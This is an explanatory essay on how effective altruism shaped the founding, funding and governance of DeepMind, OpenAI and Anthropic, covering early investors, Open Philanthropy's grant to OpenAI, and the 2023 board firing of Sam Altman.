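# Effective altruism's influence on the founding, staffing and strategy of AI labs

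## What effective altruism is and what counts as influence on a lab

Effective altruism (EA) is the practice of using evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most and then acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement built around that practice. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, describes EA as both an intellectual and a practical project, and the EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism* repeats that wording. The movement began with charity for the world's poorest people. Since the early 2010s it has also supplied money, recruits and arguments to people who worry about advanced AI, and some of this support has reached the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

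Three labs matter most here. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit whose founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in 2021, when the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found it. It listed on the stock market in November 2026.

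### From charity to AI risk

According to *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), most effective altruists trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Writing about a famine in Bangladesh, Singer argued that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter so little compared with a death. His general principle was that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought it made no moral difference whether the child was ten yards or ten thousand miles away.

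That is an argument for giving, but it leaves open where to give. GiveWell began as an attempt to answer that question. Eight friends who worked in finance were trying to choose charities in their spare time and found that hardly anyone published useful evidence of results. Private foundations refused their requests for help. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began researching charities full-time, as GiveWell's *Our Story* recounts.

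The Oxford side of the movement started two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord decided to give away a large part of his income, and he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It had 23 founding members, according to *Giving What We Can is celebrating our 15th birthday*. It now has 11,207 members, and the wider community has donated more than $500 million, according to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*.

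In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers instead of donations and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The two Oxford groups wanted to pay staff, so they needed a legal entity, and they voted on its name that December. MacAskill had pushed for "effective altruism", others for "rational altruism" or "strategic altruism", and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. The founders intended the centre to have no public presence, but it now runs the movement's online forum and its EA Global conferences.

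Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, grew out of GiveWell. In 2011, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, asked GiveWell for advice on giving away their fortune. This led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that would consider any cause anywhere. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and had directed over $4 billion in grants by the time it took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

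Effective altruism turned towards AI in stages. GiveWell Labs started to look at global catastrophic risks in 2013. In the summer of 2015, a key event at the largest EA Global conference was a panel on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried that such concerns were crowding out extreme poverty. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and do little or no research on careers in other areas.

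Ordinary members' priorities shifted too, but less. Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey had changed their main cause since joining. Most of those who switched had left global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risk. Global poverty led the first survey, in 2015, by a clear margin, but AI risk had caught up by 2024. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that 35% of about 1,850 respondents called AI risk a top priority, while 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than the rest did.

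Donations follow a different pattern from opinions. In 2025 pledgers gave 48% of their donations to global health and wellbeing and 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes more than AI. So people who speak of "EA money" near an AI lab usually mean money from a few very large donors, and rarely from the typical pledger.

### Three things that are not the same as EA

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) fairly described it as a growing strain within the movement, but many effective altruists reject it. When Pedersen and Moss asked whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, the answers clustered into two groups.

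People can worry about AI without being longtermists. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can fear for people already alive. A reader of the survey raised this point, and the reply was that respondents who rated AI safety highly also gave far more of their imaginary budget to "longtermist" causes. That comparison seems to be weak evidence, because the budget category explicitly included global catastrophic risks.

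Better evidence comes from the separate question about the far future, where respondents who agreed did tend to rate AI risk higher. People who hold one view often hold the other, but some hold only one.

The rationalist community, centred on the forum LessWrong, overlaps with EA and began worrying about AI before EA did. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. The phrase had appeared even earlier, in 2003, on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman technology. The contributor who used it compared a $1,000 gift to an AIDS foundation with other uses of the money, and concluded that work on the "Singularity", the arrival of superhuman intelligence, did more good. The case for AI as a cause therefore predates the EA movement, though EA now gets the credit or blame for it.

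Concern about AI extends far beyond either community. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might be expected to take control eventually. In a recent *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Few of those people can be effective altruists, though groups with EA funding may have reached some of them indirectly.

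### Four kinds of tie

In September 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, wrote that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" and that Dario Amodei was among the very first effective altruists. The claim opens *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Three days earlier Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, had reported that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, while also noting deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Much of the quarrel comes from running together four different ties:

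- calling oneself an effective altruist;
- having signed the Giving What We Can pledge, which is public and not legally binding (the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started for the very rich, is something else);
- having worked for an EA organisation or taken its money;
- holding ideas that effective altruists also hold.

None of these implies any other. Giving What We Can runs the pledge but does not require its staff to sign it, so even working there does not prove that someone has signed. Grants are even weaker evidence. Coefficient Giving has funded the World Health Organization and the Nobel laureate David Baker's work on protein design, but the funding does not show that Baker uses the label or has any particular view of AI.

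The pledge is a promise about income. A doctor could keep it for forty years by paying for vaccines, without ever using the words "effective altruism", working for an EA group or thinking about AI. Many effective altruists cannot have taken the lifetime pledge, since it has 11,207 signatories and Singer, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), describes a collective of tens of thousands of people. Most must also earn their living outside EA organisations, since even Coefficient Giving has only about 150 staff. Effective altruists are also split over longtermism, so the label alone doesn't show what a person believes.

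Sharing ideas with effective altruism is the weakest evidence that the movement influenced a lab. An executive who compares charities by results, or fears a catastrophe from AI, may have got those ideas elsewhere. Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. Her article is hostile to the movement, but this point is equally useful to its defenders and critics.

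Elon Musk appears to have only one of the four ties, a shared idea, which is the weakest evidence of influence. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his own philosophy. He spoke at EA Global in 2015, but a conference talk is neither a job nor a grant. He has not officially joined the movement, and there is no public report that he took the 10% pledge. Bloomberg News looked at his charitable contributions for 2021 and saw little sign of EA in them.

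Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is harder to classify. He gave a keynote at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, funds work on existential risk, and was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. His ideas clearly overlap with the movement's. But he gives money to EA causes, and the tie of jobs and grants applies to people who receive it. He can fairly be called a donor to EA causes but not "EA-funded", and calling him an effective altruist would require evidence that he accepts the name. His concern about AI also came through Yudkowsky's writings, so the rationalist community is at least as close to its source as EA is.

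### Influence as a difference made

Influence on a lab is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done without a particular person, grant or idea. It can come through money, seats on boards and bodies of trustees, staff, or ideas about which risks matter. Personal ties do not establish influence on their own, because any claim of influence depends on what would probably have happened otherwise.

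Suppose an EA-affiliated donor invests $10 million in a young lab. If another investor was ready to put in the same sum on the same terms, the donor changed little except who owned the shares. If nobody else was, the lab might have started a year later or not at all. Similarly, a director matters if a likely replacement would have voted differently, and a researcher matters if the next candidate would have done different work. The influence of ideas is hardest to judge, because a lab could have picked up the same idea from a novel, a computer scientist or its own experiments.

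Whether a lab would have acted differently without EA depends on what "without EA" means. It could mean that a particular director never joined the board and someone else took the seat. It could also mean that the same director served without having spent years in the movement, in which case they might have voted the same way. A claim about EA's influence usually needs the second comparison. The movement can also matter when no individual member does. If two EA donors are each ready to fund a lab, the lab could do without either one, but it may still depend on the movement that produced both.

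Musk's part in founding OpenAI illustrates the test. In August 2014, he warned publicly that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He spoke at EA Global a year later and helped found OpenAI about four months after that. He probably spoke at the conference because he was already worried about AI, so the talk does little to explain OpenAI. EA may still have influenced him through ideas, since his 2014 warning recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is close to the movement. But Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since 2002, before the movement existed. Crediting EA with Musk's part in OpenAI would require evidence that EA led him to the book or changed what he did after reading it.

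Such strong evidence is rare. Records made at the time, for example of a rival offer or a split vote, are better evidence than later recollections, and it also helps to compare the lab with a similar one that lacked the tie. Recollections need particular care on this subject. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder, the prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud, people at the labs had a reason to play down their connections with the movement, and its critics had a reason to emphasize them.

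## Investors and grants in the labs' early years

Some early investors in the labs bought shares to make a profit, while others bought them mainly so that they could press the labs' leaders about safety. Grantmakers received no shares, though a grant can also give the funder influence.

It is hard to tell whether an investor wanted profit or influence over the company, because the same shares make the owner rich either way if the company succeeds. Usually the only direct evidence of motive is what the investor said years later, and someone whose shares have risen sharply has a reason to remember being motivated by worry about AI rather than by profit. The terms of the deal are better evidence, since an investor who wanted influence would normally have asked for a board seat, a vote or at least regular access to the founders.

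### DeepMind's first backers

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman intelligence. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men, and that Hassabis had planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm went on to invest £1.4 million of the £2 million raised by Hassabis's company, DeepMind.

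Thiel invested in DeepMind for a return, not to slow AI down, and he also wanted the technology. In 2009 he had told the same conference that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not a robot uprising. He and the other early investors earned about 5,000% when Google bought DeepMind.

He had no tie to EA when he invested, and the movement did not yet have its name. He gave keynote speeches at the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014, but the first came three years after the investment. He also donated for some years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, though these donations suggest a tie to the rationalist community more than to EA.

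Musk had no EA tie when he invested in DeepMind either. He spoke at EA Global in 2015, after the company's sale to Google. About two years after Thiel invested, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and arranged to tour SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon bought shares in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He later gave *Vanity Fair* much the same reason, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). Horizons Ventures, a venture capital firm that also backed DeepMind, has no known EA tie.

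Jaan Tallinn's fund stayed out of DeepMind's first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was also a director, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn* records, so he had more say than his stake suggests.

Tallinn was sceptical about the danger from AI until March 2009, when four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport changed his mind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He told Semafor that his investment philosophy was to "displace money that doesn’t care". On the podcast Manifold, he said he wanted a voice in the companies and tried not to speed them up, so he always stayed a small investor. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), he listed the growth of the EA movement among the things that had gone well. But he reached DeepMind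 through the same circle around Yudkowsky that Hassabis had used to reach Thiel.

Tallinn's plan makes sense only if the lab could have raised the money elsewhere, so that a worried investor replaces an indifferent one and the lab grows no faster. Otherwise, the worried investor's money lets the lab build more. It is also unclear how much difference an investor's influence at DeepMind could have made, since its founders were already worried. All three had connections to Yudkowsky, and they believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build the technology.

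### The promise Google made

By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis felt he had no choice but to sell once the technology giants began bidding for researchers, but Hodson says the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. The founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists must oversee any artificial general intelligence the company built. Facebook offered the founders more money but rejected the conditions. The founders sold to Google in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

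The founders turned down the richer offer, which is good evidence that they were serious about their conditions. There is much less evidence that their investors had pushed them to set those conditions. Metz and colleagues attribute the conditions to the founders, and *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, names Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

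The promise also had legal force, at least on paper. Hodson reports that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement was solid protection, not just a gesture by Google. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board, which would have made it less independent than their original demand implied.

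The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk no longer owned any of DeepMind because Google had bought the whole company. He had made a profit but was unhappy about losing his foothold.

DeepMind's independence then shrank. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. The agreement, as Hodson describes it, covered AGI and not hospital software, so the move did not break it but did show how little it protected. According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told staff in 2021 that talks about a more autonomous structure had ended and that an ethics board of mainly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this was the old board with new members or a different body, but in either case it was not the independent oversight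 the founders had asked for.

The ban on military use did not last either. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Senior managers had insisted beforehand that Google would not sign. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen. Even DeepMind's founders, who had far more bargaining power in 2014 than any holder of 1%, did not win lasting terms. By the time of the Pentagon deal, the early investors had no shares left and could not object as shareholders.

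### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, mainly to gain influence there. The money was for general support, paid as $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the funding itself. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and visit the office about once a week. He planned to argue there for research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

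OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. General support helped pay for all of OpenAI's work, most of which at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI capabilities.

The $30 million for OpenAI was much more than Open Philanthropy had given anyone else working on risks from AI, and it expected readers to be surprised. It mainly argued that if "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically, arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a lab that important, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also believed its presence could make safety research more respectable and open up careers for people who wanted to do it.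 It could accept a small chance of success if the possible benefit was very large.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a mistake, because a lab might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected that new ones might appear.

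Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties on the page. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy says that it relied largely on its technical advisors in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the best fit, but not which advisors, or whether the two who worked at OpenAI took part in that judgement. Nothing here shows that the grant was improper, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing the facts, but these ties make the page weak evidence that outsiders had judged OpenAI on its merits. Later grants are harder to check for such ties because Open Philanthropy generally stopped including these disclosures in its public write-ups in August 2017.

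OpenAI's founders and first donors had pledged up to $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant came to about 3% of the headline figure. It was probably a good deal more than 3% of what OpenAI could actually spend, because a pledge is not cash. Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too much of any one group's budget, but it said it was comfortable with its share here because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

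Tallinn came close to funding OpenAI as well. He offered to support its safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but in the end he provided no money.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

People with EA ties supplied far more of Anthropic's early money. Tallinn led the company's $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn had known Amodei through MIRI and contacted him as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company.

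Tallinn had mixed feelings about the investment. He liked the idea of a lab that focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might speed everyone up. Leading the round also seems at odds with his rule of staying small. His investment was nonetheless a clear attempt to gain influence over the lab. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy and shared his worries. Much less is known about what Moskovitz wanted from his shares, which he later transferred.

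Anthropic's second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, put in $500 million of that for about 8% of the company. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the price implied a value of about $6.3 billion for Anthropic. FTX's shares came without votes or a board seat. These terms look like those of someone investing for a return, because they gave Bankman-Fried no formal say in how Anthropic worked to make AI safer. As an EA donor, he may still have hoped that the money would help it do so.

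FTX supplied $500 million, or about 71%, of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. The share from people with EA ties was higher, because Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested.

FTX's collapse into bankruptcy in November 2022 badly damaged the movement's reputation. FTX's Anthropic shares passed to the lawyers recovering money for its customers, and in March 2024 they agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that 24 buyers took 29.5 million shares, which works out to about $30 each. At that price the whole stake was worth roughly $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid less than two years earlier.

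The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was ATIC Third International Investment, which took 16.6 million shares for about $500 million. It has links to Mubadala, an investment fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, spent about $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent about $44 million. The Ford Foundation also bought shares. Earlier that year, a lawyer for FTX had told a court that customers and creditors would probably get all their money back. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) lists the Anthropic stake and a rebound in cryptocurrency prices among the reasons.

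None of the $884 million went to Anthropic, which had received its $500 million in 2022 and kept it. The sale transferred most of that block of shares from an EA donor's company to investors looking for a return.

All of these sums now look small. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed to list its shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its first two rounds make up about 0.5% of that. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used only about $10 billion of the money it raised, and the first two rounds equal about 7% of that amount. Even that probably understates their importance, because a new company cannot train models with money that it will raise four years later.

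### Would the labs exist without this money?

DeepMind would almost certainly have got started without money from investors worried about AI, such as Tallinn. Thiel supplied 70% of its first £2 million, and Tallinn invested only in later rounds. Someone else could probably have bought Tallinn's 1%. Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel may have mattered more than any worried investor's money, but that help came from the rationalist community, before EA had its name. Even the introduction may not have been essential, since Hassabis had spent a year working on a way to meet Thiel and was about to speak at the conference Thiel funded.

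OpenAI had been running for more than a year when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and the lab's origins owe more to the sale of DeepMind. Metz and colleagues describe Musk as angry at losing DeepMind and convinced that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was far too relaxed about AI. Musk helped to found OpenAI a few months after he and Page quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in July 2015.

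People on the EA Forum argued about a more serious possibility, that OpenAI would have run out of money without the grant, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. One commenter, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, put the probability of OpenAI not starting up at "effectively 0%". Without the $30 million, the commenter thought, OpenAI would most likely have sought investors sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. The original donors might also have given more.

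Another participant doubted this, arguing that frontier AI research is unpredictable, like paying $1 million a time to draw balls from an urn with very few winners. An extra $30 million would buy more draws, the participant said, and without it OpenAI might have given up on an approach just before it worked and had nothing impressive to show Microsoft. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of the AI start-up Vicarious, replied that labs don't raise money that way. In the commenter's experience, investors put in money when someone got excited about the story and the lab passed smaller milestones along the way.

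The first commenter's argument is stronger, though "effectively 0%" may overstate it. OpenAI's researchers had strong reputations, and it could have raised a small sum on a modest result. But in February 2018, about a year into the grant, Musk left and OpenAI urgently needed new money. Microsoft did not invest its $1 billion until 2019. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was probably worth more in that gap than anyone had expected in 2017. If the commenter is right about the most likely alternative, the grant also delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors, which is not what the grant's critics usually accuse it of.

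Anthropic's case is the hardest to judge. Without FTX's $500 million or a replacement for it, the company would have had $204 million from its first two rounds. That is a lot for a lab that began with about 15 engineers and scientists. Finding another $500 million when FTX invested, in the spring of 2022, may have been difficult, because the release of ChatGPT, which set off the rush into AI, was still several months away. But Google had put in $300 million by April 2023, and later that year Amazon committed $4 billion and Google another $2 billion. Without FTX, Anthropic would probably have stayed open, either by training smaller models for a year or so or by going to one of those companies earlier and on worse terms.

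Without Tallinn and Moskovitz as well, Anthropic's survival would have been much less certain, because it would have needed a different lead investor to get started. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, so other investors would surely have listened to him. Whether they would have invested as much, or asked for more control, is guesswork. A rival offer from 2021 would help settle the question, but none seems to have become public.

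If other investors were ready to fund Anthropic, Tallinn's money displaced theirs, as he intended, and the lab did not depend on him; otherwise, he helped to create the extra competitor he was worried about. By April 2023 he had concluded that his plan had failed. The labs he had backed, including Anthropic, had not signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still thought it the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing what it did.

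## Directors with EA ties at OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors could vote on who ran the lab, a power that no grant or small shareholding gave. People with EA ties sat on the board from 2017 until November 2023, when two of them and two other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within five days, and both directors with EA ties soon left the board.

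### What a director could do

OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business behind ChatGPT through a chain of subsidiaries. Microsoft and other investors owned stakes in that business but had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. The board could also dismiss the chief executive.

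OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying that mission. He said that a nonprofit's directors leave its management to others, but they choose the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, though this part of his testimony is hardly controversial.

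Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. But its weakness was that it relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. Outside directors who mostly came in for meetings had few other ways to find out what was going on.

### How people with EA ties got their seats

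Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a grant from Open Philanthropy. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews, partly to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

Very little is publicly known about how Karnofsky's board seat affected OpenAI. On the EA Forum, someone who had talked to him wrote that he had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that a single director's influence is hard to establish. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. That account is second-hand and impossible to check. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first $1 billion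 in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, so the seat was not enough to keep OpenAI from turning commercial, if that was his aim.

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant ended. In 2021 his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. According to a biography on doc.surf, Karnofsky invited Helen Toner to replace him. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI.

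According to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst. When she joined OpenAI's board, she was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy had set up with a grant of $55 million over five years. She had strong ties to EA through jobs and grants, and it matters that the departing director who chose her came from an EA funder, but these ties do not show whether she called herself an effective altruist.

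McCauley was closer to the core of the movement. She had served as a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

The other four directors in November 2023 had no known EA ties. Altman and Brockman were OpenAI's top executives. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, worried about the safety of advanced AI, as did many researchers outside the movement. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. He had been chief technology officer of Facebook, which Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded, but having worked at the same company does not tie D'Angelo to EA.

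### Five days in November 2023

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman over a video call that it was firing him, five to ten minutes before the decision took effect. The board said publicly that it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was not "consistently candid in his communications", but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and within hours he and three senior researchers quit the company.

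Microsoft had received almost no warning of the firing. By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return, and *The Verge* reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let him return. But the board missed the deadline. That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders take over.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, and Murati planned to rehire both men. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The directors had reportedly offered the chief executive job to at least two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who turned it down.

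Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, which gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday, 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

News of a deal came on Tuesday 21 November, and by the next day Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

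### The case for calling it an EA action

OpenAI's lawyers have hinted that EA ties explain the firing. When Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, one of them asked him about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, then about Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, and then about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever was only vaguely aware of Toner's link. Some people in the movement accept a milder claim, that because an EA organisation got a board seat at OpenAI, whatever its directors did there reflects on EA.

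The firing was an EA action only if the directors were effective altruists, they acted for reasons that came from EA, and those reasons decided the vote.

The claim that the directors who voted to fire Altman were effective altruists is at best half right. Toner and McCauley had ties to EA organisations, but no one has shown that Sutskever or D'Angelo, who voted with them, had any.

The evidence that Toner and McCauley acted for EA reasons comes mostly from events around the vote, and nearly all of it concerns Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported it. If Toner knew about those talks, she may have had a personal reason to want Altman gone.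 Sutskever's support for her leaving, only a few weeks before the firing, also makes it hard to see the four directors as a faction with a shared ideology.

After the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Someone who feared that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, as plenty of effective altruists did, might well say that. A lawyer for the nonprofit could also have said much the same, because the directors had a duty to benefit humanity and no duty to keep a company going for its own sake. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

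The talks with Anthropic look worse for the directors. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, that Toner seemed the most supportive of a merger and that he was the only director who opposed it. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. EA ties could explain the talks, since several of the people involved had them and Daniela Amodei was married to the former director who had picked Toner. The board had also just lost its chief executive, and may have turned to Dario Amodei because he had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. The directors had also offered the job to Friedman and Wang, neither of whom had any known connection to EA. And if Sutskever's memory is right, D'Angelo, who had no EA tie either, did not object to the merger.

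More direct evidence about the board's motive counts against the view that it fired Altman for EA reasons. In its statement, the board criticised Altman's candour. Shear, whom the board had chosen, said publicly that it had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In its summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale released no written report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the findings, and by then OpenAI had a strong incentive to present the dispute as one about personalities. Still, neither side has described the firing as a decision to slow AI down.

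### The case that the directors no longer trusted Altman

The rival explanation is that the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Its best support is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote before the firing, which makes it better evidence than the participants' later recollections. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs", and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He wrote the memo because the outside directors had asked for evidence, and he thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who had no EA tie. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to shut the discussions down.

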